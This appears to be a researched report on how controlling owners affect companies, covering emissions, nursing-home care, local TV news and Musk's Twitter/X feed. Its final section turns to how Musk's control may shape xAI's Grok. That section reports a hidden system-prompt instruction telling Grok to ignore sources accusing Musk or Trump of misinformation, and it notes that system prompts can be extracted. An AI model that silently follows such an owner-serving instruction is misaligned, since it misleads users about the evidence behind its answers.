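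Other figures on dual-class companies are mixed. A study of listings in the 1990s found that their shares sold at a discount from the start. Ritter finds that since 1980 dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable shares by 18.6 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class technology companies have lagged by 2.4. Outside technology, both kinds lagged by 12 to 14 points. The result for dual-class technology companies is an average across 309 companies, and a few very large successes can raise such an average.

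A change in the law can serve the same purpose as a purchase, because the companies didn't choose it. Belgium abolished dual-class shares in 1934. Moortgat and colleagues, whose study Adams and Ferreira also review, found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted the structure late, usually after listing, and fell slightly at companies that had had it since they were founded.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that the evidence on company value is still inconclusive, as they did in their 2008 survey. Even a clear answer wouldn't settle whether the public benefits, because a company can become more valuable by polluting if nobody makes it pay for the damage.

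### Pollution and safety under controlling owners

Dyck and colleagues measured carbon emissions in 2023 and 2024 at 3,769 listed companies in 35 countries outside the US. They counted a family as controlling a company if it was the largest shareholder and held either more than 20% of the shares, or more than 10% along with a top job or extra votes. Some of these families have a share of the votes far larger than their economic stake. At Canadian Utilities, an electricity company, the Southern family's holding company has 97.3% of the votes and 2.5% of the economic stake.

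To find out what the families wanted, the researchers had an AI search model score each one from 0 to 50 on activities such as environmental donations and campaigning, ignoring the family's own company. The Wallenbergs, who control the Swedish network company Ericsson, scored 41, while the two families behind the metals smelter Korea Zinc scored 7.

Companies whose controlling families had low scores emitted about 25% more carbon than similar companies with no controlling owner, while those whose families had high scores emitted about the same. This suggests that control doesn't simply amplify an owner's wishes. If it did, companies controlled by the greener families would on average have emitted less than companies with no controlling owner.

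The greener families did do better where cutting emissions was probably cheap. In countries with weaker climate policies, their companies emitted 13% less than companies without a controlling owner. But family companies emitted roughly a third more, whatever their owners' scores, in industries where most emissions come from companies' own chimneys and vehicles. Cuts in those industries are likely to be expensive.

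The study compares companies at a single point in time, so something else about family companies could explain the gap. It also counted every family that scored above the median as green, and the median was only 11 out of 50. The study is therefore better evidence of how indifferent owners use control than of how committed environmentalists would use it. An earlier study found lower emissions at family companies, but about two thirds of its emissions figures were estimated rather than reported.

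American studies of dual-class companies also provide some evidence against founder control. *Is Insider Control Good for Environmental Performance* (2018) found that dual-class companies do worse on environmental measures than single-class ones, and that the shortfall comes from companies whose insiders have many more votes than their stakes would give them. Small increases in insiders' votes were associated with better results. *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility* (Forst, Chavez and colleagues, 2021) found that companies with a wider gap between insiders' votes and stakes have lower social responsibility scores, mainly on the treatment of employees and local communities. Such scores tend to mix what companies do with what they publish about themselves, so they are a weaker measure than tonnes of carbon.

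One possible explanation is that a large owner pays more of the cost of reducing pollution. The economist Arthur van Benthem set out the reasoning for Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine. If a clean-air project costs a company $10 million and is worth $5 to each person nearby, a shareholder with a ten-millionth of the company pays $1 and gains $5, so they vote for it. A shareholder with 20% pays $2 million for the same $5 benefit, so they vote against it.

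This reasoning implies that a large economic stake is the problem, and that a founder with most of the votes but few of the shares should pollute less, because such a founder bears little of the cost of being clean. The American studies found the opposite, with worse results where controllers' votes most exceeded their stakes. Either these controllers didn't care much about pollution, or their freedom from outside pressure mattered more than their small share of the cost.

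Control can also make a company more responsive to what investors want. Gillan, Sekerci and Starks (2023), in *Managerial Response to Investor Environmental Demand*, used share price movements to infer when investors wanted better environmental performance. Managers responded more strongly where the largest shareholders were powerful, particularly at family and dual-class companies. A controller who sees that cleaner behaviour raises the share price can order it quickly. But this response depends on the share price, so it wouldn't help with a safety measure that investors dislike.

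There is less evidence on injuries. Finnish researchers using American data found fewer injuries at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, according to Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces*. Holding both jobs makes a chief executive more powerful, but shareholders can still vote them out, so the finding applies only loosely to founders with voting control.

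### When investors take over

Private equity firms raise money from investors, buy whole companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when these firms bought American nursing homes. Private equity firms made 128 deals to buy 1,674 of the about 12,400 for-profit homes operating between 2000 and 2017. The study covers 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people.

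After a purchase, homes took in healthier patients, who are often more profitable. These patients were less likely to die regardless of who owned the home, so simply comparing each home's death rate before and after the purchase would hide part of any harm.

Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by using distance. Patients tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and the median distance in the study was 4.8 miles. Whether the nearest home belonged to a private equity firm strongly affected where a patient went, but it was unrelated to how ill patients were on the available measures. The researchers could therefore compare similar patients who ended up under different owners largely because of their addresses.

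The death rate included deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it. Private equity ownership raised this rate by 11% of its average level when estimated with the distance method, compared with about 2% without it. This difference shows how much a study can understate harm if the owner also changes which customers it serves.

Several other changes make a real decline in care more likely:

- Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient.
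- Official quality ratings fell, most of all at homes that depended heavily on Medicare.
- Patients reported more pain and lost more mobility.
- Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most at homes with large debts.

The homes also hired more registered nurses, whose work is more medical. Higher-risk patients seem to have received the same quality of care as before. Most of the extra deaths were among healthier patients, who depended more on the assistants.

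The 11% estimate applies most directly to patients who choose a home by distance, though a further analysis gave a similar average for patients in general. The distance method doesn't account for which homes private equity firms chose to buy. They bought larger, urban homes with better-paying patients, and such homes might have responded differently from others. Earlier research on five chains in Ohio found little decline in quality but didn't examine deaths. Another study found that private equity increased nurse staffing in homes that faced plenty of competition and reduced it in homes that faced little.

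The study compares two kinds of profit-seeking owner, because all the homes in it were already run for profit. It does not test whether profit-seeking homes are worse than charitable ones.

Private equity has reduced some other kinds of harm. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* reports that injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies. Government inspectors also found fewer violations, which makes it less likely that the new owners were just hiding accidents. Injuries are associated with lower company value, and violations bring fines, so owners who want profit have a reason to prevent both.

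A nursing home loses much less when care gets worse, because government programmes provide 75% of the average home's revenue and many patients are too ill to judge quality or move elsewhere. Private equity owners appear to have pursued profit in both settings, and the effect on safety depended on whether harm cost them money.

Employees have a more direct interest in safety, because they are the ones who get hurt. The Rutgers Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) reports preliminary evidence that injuries fell about two years after American workplaces adopted employee share plans. The companies chose to adopt the plans, so managers who cared more about their workers could have caused both the adoption and the fall in injuries.

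### When news outlets change hands

Controlling owners are normal in the news business. Djankov and colleagues examined the largest newspapers and broadcasters in 97 countries in *Who Owns the Media?* (2003) and found that governments or private families owned nearly all of them. Countries with more government ownership tended to have less press freedom. This comparison between countries can't show how much ownership itself reduces press freedom, because a government that wants to silence critics may both buy newspapers and jail journalists.

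Purchases give clearer evidence. In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large American owner of local television stations with a reputation for conservative politics, bought the stations of a smaller company, Bonten, including ten that produced their own news. In a 2019 study, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain used transcripts from 743 stations across the country and compared the purchased stations with others in the same cities.

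Coverage of national politics rose by about three percentage points of airtime at the purchased stations, or a little under a minute in a half-hour programme, while coverage of local politics fell by about one and a half points. To measure political slant, Martin and McCrain checked how often each station used phrases typical of Republican or Democratic members of Congress. The purchased stations moved to the right by about one standard deviation. That is a large move for local news, although local stations differ from one another much less than politicians do.

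The same study shows that simply comparing Sinclair's stations with their rivals would have mismeasured the effect of the purchase. Stations that Sinclair already owned gave local politics almost four percentage points less airtime than their rivals did, a gap more than twice as large as the drop that followed the purchase. The purchased stations had also leaned slightly to the left beforehand, so a comparison made only after the sale would have understated how far they moved to the right.

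The stations Sinclair bought each lost about 600 households from a typical audience of about 25,000, a drop small enough to be chance. A new owner could therefore change the news without demand from viewers and without losing many of them. However, the data end about four months after the sale, and Sinclair's older stations had noticeably smaller audiences than their rivals.

The owner's politics may not explain the whole shift. Sinclair stations increased their coverage of foreign policy and of scandals involving President Trump by about the same amount, which would be odd if the company only wanted to help conservatives. Sinclair can make a national story once and show it on all its stations, while local reporting needs reporters in every town. Saving money would therefore explain the move to national news, though not obviously the move to the right.

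Other evidence on Sinclair is mixed. A study described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) followed six stations that Sinclair bought. Local news kept shrinking at five of them, but the stations' coverage showed no clear conservative shift, and they covered party politics less than before. With only six stations, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

In *Media Consolidation* (2024), Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues extended the method to purchases by the three largest American television groups. All three groups increased the time given to advertising. Coverage of local events and politics also changed a lot, but in different directions under different owners. Viewers again barely reacted. So the effects that Martin and McCrain found at Sinclair can't be explained only by a large group buying the stations.

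Allison Archer and Joshua Clinton (2018) examined how a single powerful owner might affect a newspaper's coverage by studying Rupert Murdoch's 2007 purchase of the *Wall Street Journal*. They compared 27 months of the *Journal*'s front-page stories and editorials with those of the *New York Times*. After the sale, politics took up much more of the *Journal*'s front page, relative to the *Times*, but the amount of politics on its opinion pages didn't change.

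Their study covers only one purchase, made shortly before a presidential election and a financial crisis. A business newspaper might have responded to those events differently from the *Times* under any owner. The study also measures how much political coverage the newspaper printed, not which side it took.

### What carries over to AI companies and platforms

The contrast between nursing homes and workplace injuries probably applies best to AI companies. Customers soon notice if a chatbot is slow or often wrong, so any owner who wants their money has a reason to fix it. Customers can't tell whether the developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities, and the people a dangerous model harms may not be customers. Investors are therefore likely to support safety measures that customers can see and neglect the rest, unless a law or a lawsuit makes the company pay.

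The size of the nursing home effect doesn't apply to AI companies. Private equity firms bought those homes outright and left many of them with heavy debt. The large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic bought minority stakes and put money into the companies, so pressure from them would take a different form, such as conditions on the next round of funding.

Like television stations, social platforms choose what a large audience sees, and users who have friends on a platform may be even slower to leave than television viewers. The same research method works for platforms if outsiders recorded enough of the content before the platform changed hands. Recording a platform is harder than recording television because each user sees a different algorithmic feed, rather than the same news programme as everyone else in the city, and the platform can change the ranking without telling anyone.

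Sinclair's case also shows why an owner's motives are hard to infer from content alone. If a platform shows more content favouring its owner's politics after a sale, the owner may have ordered the change, or new managers may have cut costs or sought attention in ways that happened to produce it. Distinguishing these explanations requires other evidence, such as internal messages or changes in the ranking code.

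Findings on how the value of dual-class companies changes with age are a poor guide to individual AI companies. Alphabet listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both long ago passed the age at which the average dual-class company starts to sell at a discount, and both have become much more valuable since.

The newest AI companies also have stronger or more unusual protections than most companies in these studies. Excluding takeovers, ordinary dual-class companies replace their chief executives about as often as other companies do, at roughly 7% a year in a sample of 79 that Adams and Ferreira discuss. That finding doesn't apply to SpaceX, whose board can't dismiss Musk.

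Anthropic's planned structure is even harder to compare with an older company's. Under its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, its seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a single share with no economic rights, while a trust would elect most of the board (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Studies of the control gap at ordinary companies provide little evidence about how this combination would work.

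The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare disasters. Researchers can count deaths in nursing homes and tonnes of carbon every year, but the worst harms people fear from AI might happen once or never. If a careless owner doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from about 90% to 82%. Researchers would therefore have to compare the precautions that companies take, because disasters would come too rarely and too late to show which owners had been careless.

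## Did Musk's purchase of Twitter change what its users see?

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on October 27, 2022, and renamed it X the following July. Twitter had been a listed company with one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. After the sale, Musk owned most of it and was its chief executive until June 2023. Large platforms rarely pass so suddenly from many shareholders to one person, so the purchase offers a test of the effects of ownership, much like Sinclair's purchases of television stations.

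There is good evidence that the platform changed, but it is harder to show that Musk caused the change because so much happened at once. Most of Twitter's staff left within about a month, some users moved to rival sites, and the United States held midterm elections twelve days after the sale. Whether the result was harmful depends partly on how much a person values free expression.

### The feed already favoured the right

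In 2016 Twitter introduced an algorithmic feed, in which software chooses and orders the posts. The company kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group of nearly 2 million active accounts with a larger group that had the algorithmic feed. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter.

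They took tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020 and calculated how much the algorithm raised each party's reach:

amplification = (share of users reached with the algorithmic feed ÷ share reached without it) − 1.

The algorithm increased every major party's reach, but in six of the seven countries the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, the algorithm raised the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In the United Kingdom, it raised the Conservatives' reach by 176% and Labour's by 112%. There was no clear difference in Germany. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

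The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians individually, and a politician's party did not predict how much the algorithm helped them. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party can share an audience. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach ten people on the chronological feed, with no overlap, and the algorithm doubles each audience to twenty. The party's combined reach stays at twenty if both now reach the same people, but rises to forty if their audiences still don't overlap.

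The experiment probably understates the algorithm's effect, because users in the control group still saw posts that other people had found through the algorithm and shared. It also does not explain the tilt toward right-wing parties, which may simply have used Twitter in ways that the algorithm rewarded.

Before he bought Twitter, Musk accused it of a left-wing bias, partly in which posts and accounts it removed. The experiment didn't test removals. But Twitter's ranking of posts already favoured the right two years before the sale, so a similar tilt on X today isn't by itself evidence that Musk caused it.

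### Slurs and bots after the sale

Musk promised looser moderation and an end to spam bots. Within weeks Twitter had restored Donald Trump's account, dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and disbanded the council of outside organisations that advised it on safety. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, measured hate speech through 2022. They collected tweets containing any of 49 hateful terms at random times each day, then used software to discard any that were non-toxic or mainly pornographic. Hateful tweets rose sharply after the purchase, while ordinary tweets held steady.

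The researchers also followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November. The hateful share of their tweets quadrupled immediately after the sale, then fell but stayed above October's level. This suggests that the overall rise came at least partly from existing users changing their behaviour. However, the researchers chose some of these people because of what they posted after the sale, which may exaggerate the jump.

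*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, covered the period to June 2023 and used a slightly narrower list of terms. Hateful posts averaged about 2,200 a week before the purchase and 3,200 after it, a rise of about 50%. Posts containing three common English words, used as a comparison, rose by 8%. Racist posts increased by 42% and homophobic ones by about 30%. Transphobic posts more than tripled, from about 115 a week to 418.

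X's reply to such findings was that it offered "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach": it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to few people. Musk said in December 2022 that views of hate speech were falling. Researchers could not check this directly because they had no view counts from before the sale, so Hickey and colleagues used likes, which were fairly closely related to views in 2023. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70% in total. Most of that came from the larger number of posts, since likes per post rose by only 13%:

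1.5 × 1.13 ≈ 1.7.

Likes per ordinary post rose by 7%. So, judging by likes, the average hateful post became no less visible, and the number of hateful posts rose by 50%. X may have defined hate differently. It has treated "cisgender", a standard term for people who are not transgender, as a slur, and it did not publish the method behind its claims.

The weekly counts are tiny for a platform of X's size. In the same weeks, users wrote about 18 million posts containing the three common words. The counts cover only open slurs in English, though, and miss the coded language that extremist groups often use to avoid moderators.

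Hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over, so his first decisions as owner can't have started the increase. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users expected him to allow more of it. If that is right, an owner's reputation can change a platform before he gives any orders. Outside events also contributed. The largest spike came in April 2023 during a boycott of Bud Light, a beer brand that had worked with a transgender influencer. Without that week, the overall increase was still 44%.

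Musk had promised to rid Twitter of bots, but he had not done so by June 2023. Groups of accounts that posted in suspiciously similar ways were about as active as before the sale. Software that estimates how automated an account looks gave randomly chosen accounts higher scores after the sale. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies, which often come from spammers, also increased. However, the 2023 study found fewer accounts that resembled *astroturf* bots, which fake popular support for a politician. Average scores may also have risen partly because human users left.

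### Which accounts gained an audience

If users who liked Musk's politics became more active, accounts they agreed with would gain attention even if the algorithm stayed the same. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (Barrie, 2022) examined this using 961 accounts with close links to far-right networks. All had bought a blue tick during three days in November when Musk first put it on sale. Twitter had previously given this badge to accounts whose identity it had checked.

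Barrie compared each account with its own past and allowed for how much it posted. Retweets of these accounts rose by 70% after the purchase. For 933 other accounts that had also bought a blue tick, they rose by 28%. Barrie estimated both changes in logarithms, so the extra growth for the contentious accounts is

e^(0.536 − 0.246) − 1 ≈ 34%.

The badge itself seems to have made no further difference. Barrie attributes the growth to sympathetic people who joined Twitter or returned after Musk signalled that he would relax the rules. This explanation fits the early rise in hate speech, but Barrie had no data on who was retweeting and could not rule out that the algorithm contributed.

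### Musk's own posts

The most direct allegation that Musk used his power over the feed concerns his own account. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that he was angry because President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had drawn far more views than Musk's. According to its sources inside the company, about 80 engineers worked on the problem and changed the system to multiply the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk called the story false and said that his likes and views over six months showed no unusual boost.

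By chance, researchers had been recording people's feeds that same month. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reused these recordings, which cover February 11 to 27, beginning the day before the Super Bowl. They show each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same moment. Most of the 806 participants leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

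Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. His score on the study's measure of centrality, which reflects how many people an account reaches, rose from 0.27 to 0.52. No other account gained nearly as much. The accounts whose centrality fell most included the satirical site The Onion, the Associated Press and the *New York Times*.

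Popularity is one possible explanation, because Musk was the most followed account in the sample and the algorithm favours posts that many people like. But the US president's official account reached 74 people in the chronological feeds, not far behind Musk, and the algorithm reduced that to 68. A special boost for Musk could produce this contrast, but so could Musk's posts provoking far more reactions than the president's, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

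Right-leaning accounts also gained reach from the algorithm, but this advantage disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for whether Musk had replied to or retweeted an account, what kind of verification it had, and how it posted. Accounts gained reach if they stirred up conflict and, above all, if Musk had interacted with them. The researchers conclude that the algorithm may not have favoured right-leaning accounts for their politics as such.

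Even after the same adjustments, left-leaning accounts lost reach compared with neutral ones, so a political difference remained. Musk had also interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected by chance, but with only 28 left-leaning ones, about half the expected number. If his replies bring an account a larger audience, they are one way his politics affect the feed, and adjusting for them hides part of his influence. But the study wasn't an experiment, and Musk may have replied mostly to accounts that were already becoming popular.

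A second jump came in July 2024. *Tech billionaire Elon Musk's social media posts have had a 'sudden boost'* (Andrejevic and Graham, 2024) tracked engagement with posts by Musk and other prominent users, then compared Republican-leaning with Democratic-leaning accounts. The abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, describes a sudden change around mid-July that affected all the accounts examined. The pattern appeared to favour Musk and some Republican-leaning accounts, according to Tech Policy Press' *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X*, which calls the findings preliminary.

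The change coincides with July 13, when Musk endorsed Trump. Heise online's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* notes that a gunman tried to kill Trump the same day. An assassination attempt would send people to political accounts, particularly Republican ones, even if the algorithm hadn't changed. Engagement figures can't settle the question because they record only how readers react to posts. To distinguish a secret adjustment to the algorithm from the effect of the news, researchers would have needed recordings of algorithmic and chronological feeds from before and after that day, like the ones from February 2023.

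### What X recommended during the 2024 election

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) created 120 accounts to see what X would show each one, and ran them from October 2 to November 19, 2024. A quarter followed left-leaning politicians and news outlets, a quarter right-leaning ones, a quarter a balanced mix, and a quarter nobody.

The accounts that followed nobody saw roughly what X shows a new user. Among the 20 accounts X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones made up 30% of what they saw and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the 100 most recommended, the shares were 31% and 21%. The measure gives more weight to posts near the top of the feed. An account that follows nobody has an empty chronological feed, so there is no chronological baseline for these figures. The tilt could therefore come from the algorithm, or from right-leaning accounts becoming the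 most popular on X after many left-leaning users quit.

Musk was among the accounts that X showed less often to the left-leaning test accounts than to the balanced ones. So in late 2024 the algorithm still adjusted his visibility to users' tastes. This is consistent with a moderate boost for everyone, but not with a rule that pushed his posts to all users regardless of taste.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024 (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). A language model operated each account as a fixed persona, such as a conservative or progressive of a certain age, and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. The model read both feeds on every account, so the researchers could compare what the same user saw in each.

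The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts by 23%, from 14.9% in the chronological feed to about 18%. The proportional increase was similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. The algorithm made no clear difference to left-leaning posts overall, but it cut them by 17% for right-leaning users. It also raised the share of toxic posts by 39%, and the whole increase was in left-leaning users' feeds.

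The two audits' findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Ye and colleagues found that left-leaning accounts saw more left-leaning commentators than balanced accounts did, whereas Morosini and colleagues compared each user's algorithmic feed with posts from the accounts the user followed. A progressive's feed can therefore show more left-leaning commentators than a balanced account's feed and still be further to the right than the posts from accounts that person follows.

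Posts from accounts that users don't follow made up about 37% of X's algorithmic feed in 2023 and about half in late 2024, according to Ye and colleagues. Whoever controls how X picks those posts now influences more of what people read.

### What the feed does to opinions

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing more conservative posts changes people's minds. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users of X, randomly assigned each one to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study. The results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

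About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed, and off for those who had used the algorithmic one. The table gives each effect in percentage points, compared with similar people who kept the same feed.

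| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

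All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The test of switching it off had three times as many participants, so it was large enough to detect a change of similar size.

Switching on the feed algorithm moved people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of political attitudes, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. In an interview for PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said that effects of this size are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats hardly moved. Users did not become noticeably more likely to identify with a party or more hostile to the other side.

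Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect, probably because people keep following the accounts they discover. Those who switched it on started following more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in these users' *chronological* feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who had been on the algorithmic feed for years presumably already followed such accounts, and turning the algorithm off left those follows in place.

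Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that the two groups were different kinds of people. The chronological feed was not the default, so its users had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after adjusting for such traits, but a trait the survey missed, such as a wish to control what one reads, could still contribute to it.

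### An effect of the algorithm is not an effect of the owner

Everyone in the *Nature* experiment was using X under Musk. The experiment compares two feeds under one owner, while a test of the purchase would have to compare owners. The difference-in-differences method that Martin and McCrain used for Sinclair shows what is missing:

effect of the new owner on ranking = (algorithmic − chronological, under Musk) − (algorithmic − chronological, before Musk).

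Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm under Musk moved users' opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. No comparable experiment took place before the sale, so the old algorithm's effect on opinions is unknown. It was probably not zero, since the algorithm already favoured the right in 2020. Musk's ownership would account for the whole shift if the old algorithm had no effect, and for none of it if the old algorithm had the same effect.

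Huszár and colleagues measured how many people legislators' tweets reached, whereas the later studies measured what share of a feed was conservative, so the earlier results can't serve as a baseline for the later ones. Even if the measures matched, subtracting one result from the other would miss changes that affect both the algorithmic and chronological feeds. For example, if Musk restores a banned account and a user follows it, its posts appear in the chronological feed as well.

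The algorithm's treatment of established institutions is a better clue to the owner's influence than its balance between left and right. In 2020 the algorithm raised the reach of every major party's legislators. In February 2023 it reduced the reach of accounts with a government or business badge, according to Efstratiou and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues found that in the summer of 2023 the algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often.

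Musk had said he wanted a change in this direction. In November 2022 he attacked the old blue ticks, which had gone mainly to institutions and public figures, as a "lords & peasants system". That doesn't prove he ordered the change. The studies define official accounts differently and cover different countries, and an algorithm designed to keep people on X would rank news posts lower anyway, because they usually link to other sites.

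### Notes, published code and fewer removals

Musk's defenders say that the studies of hate speech count the harms of his approach and leave out its benefits. Under the earlier owners, moderators removed lawful posts. A company with a rule against COVID-19 misinformation must decide which claims are false while scientists still disagree, and it will sometimes be wrong. Users who can now say what they think without risking a ban have benefited, and a count of slurs doesn't measure that benefit.

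Many conservatives also believed that Twitter punished them more than it punished the left. Unequal punishment doesn't prove bias, since right-leaning users may have broken the rules more often, as research cited by Efstratiou and colleagues suggests. But that doesn't settle whether the rules themselves were good. Most of the slurs that Hickey and colleagues counted are legal to use in the United States. They cite serious harms, such as distress among the people targeted and a link with hate crimes, but neither of their studies measured whether these harms increased after the sale.

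X now relies heavily on Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. Twitter began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Musk renamed it and extended it worldwide. It doesn't publish a note just because most people like it. Software predicts each volunteer's rating of each note with a formula:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

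If only one political side likes a Community Note, the scoring formula counts its good ratings as a product of shared politics, and its helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when people who normally disagree find the note useful, and X displays the note once the score passes a threshold. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

Community Notes limits Musk's power more than anything else he has kept or introduced at X. Volunteers have attached notes to his own posts. Research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which Efstratiou and colleagues cite, found that notes flag Republicans more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation, so the system doesn't simply follow Musk's politics. But a post can spread widely before enough people have rated a correction. Community Notes also depends on Musk's continued consent. In February 2025 he complained that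 governments and traditional media were gaming the system and said that X was working to fix it.

X also published much of the code for its recommendation algorithm on March 31, 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) says this release opened the ranking system to public audit. People who read the code soon found labels that marked whether a tweet came from a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company probably used the labels for testing and monitoring rather than to promote anyone, but outsiders learned of them only because of the release.

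The published code alone doesn't reveal which posts will rank highest, because the algorithm ranks them with a neural network of about 48 million parameters, numbers that it learns from users' behaviour. The company was also restricting access to its data during the period when it published the code. Hickey and colleagues lost their access to X's research data partway through their study, and later teams had to pay volunteers or build fake accounts to see what the feed contained.

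### What the changes cost Musk

Twitter earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, its last full year as a listed company. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, which would be a drop of more than $2 billion a year from the 2021 level. Advertisers had worried from the start about appearing beside offensive posts. More of them, including Apple, Disney and IBM, left that November after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. He later called the post foolish but told the departing companies, with an obscenity, that he didn't want their money. In 2024 X sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott.

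By 2024, the investment firm Fidelity, which helped fund the purchase, had lowered its estimate of the value of its stake by more than 70%. When xAI bought X in March 2025, the deal valued X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. Because Musk was on both sides of the deal, that price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

Because Musk owned most of X, he bore most of the loss himself. Some of the loss may have come from misjudgement or a weak advertising market. But Musk had said before the purchase that he was not buying Twitter to make money, and he kept the same approach after advertisers began to leave. A board answerable to ordinary shareholders would probably have reversed that approach or replaced him. A different owner with the same control could have accepted losses to moderate more strictly.

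## Has Musk's control affected how Grok behaves and how it is released?

Musk has controlled xAI since he founded it in 2023, so researchers cannot compare Grok under different owners, as they tried to do with Twitter. But xAI writes some of Grok's instructions in plain English and has published many of them, and Musk has publicly complained about particular answers and promised to change them. For a few episodes, these instructions and statements are better evidence of Musk's influence than anything researchers have found about X's feed.

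The evidence that Musk gave an instruction is stronger for some episodes than for others. It is *direct* if his own words, a document or a witness connects him to an instruction. It is *consistent* with an instruction if the change suited his stated views or aims but nobody has shown that he asked for it. For some episodes, there is no evidence that he gave an instruction.

### How an owner can change a chatbot

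A developer trains a model on a large amount of text, then *fine-tunes* it, which means rewarding the kinds of answer the developer prefers. When a user starts a conversation, the software gives the model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. The model may also search the web or X before it answers.

| What an owner can change | Effect | What outsiders can see |
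|---|---|---|
| Training data | Determines which facts and views the model learns | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Makes some kinds of answer more likely | The answers, but rarely the reasons for them |
| System prompt | Changes tone, topics and trusted sources at once | The text, if the company publishes it or someone extracts it |
| Search sources | Determines what the model reads before answering | Often the searches themselves, if the app displays them |
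| Filters | Block certain requests or results | Roughly where the limits are, by trial and error |
| Release dates | Determine who gets a model or feature, and after how much testing | The date, but the tests only if the company publishes them |

Staff can edit a system prompt in minutes, while retraining a model is slow and expensive. Prompt edits are also the easiest changes to catch, so most of the evidence about Musk's influence on Grok concerns them. An owner could hide a change more easily by making it through training data or fine-tuning.

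### Two edits that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, said that Musk had not been involved, and removed the instruction. Grok's answers did not always favor Musk at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Babuschkin had also had to correct answers that named both Musk and Trump as deserving the death penalty. There is no evidence that Musk ordered the February edit. If xAI's account is right, an employee tried to protect Musk without being asked, and influence of this kind is hard to trace because it involves no order.

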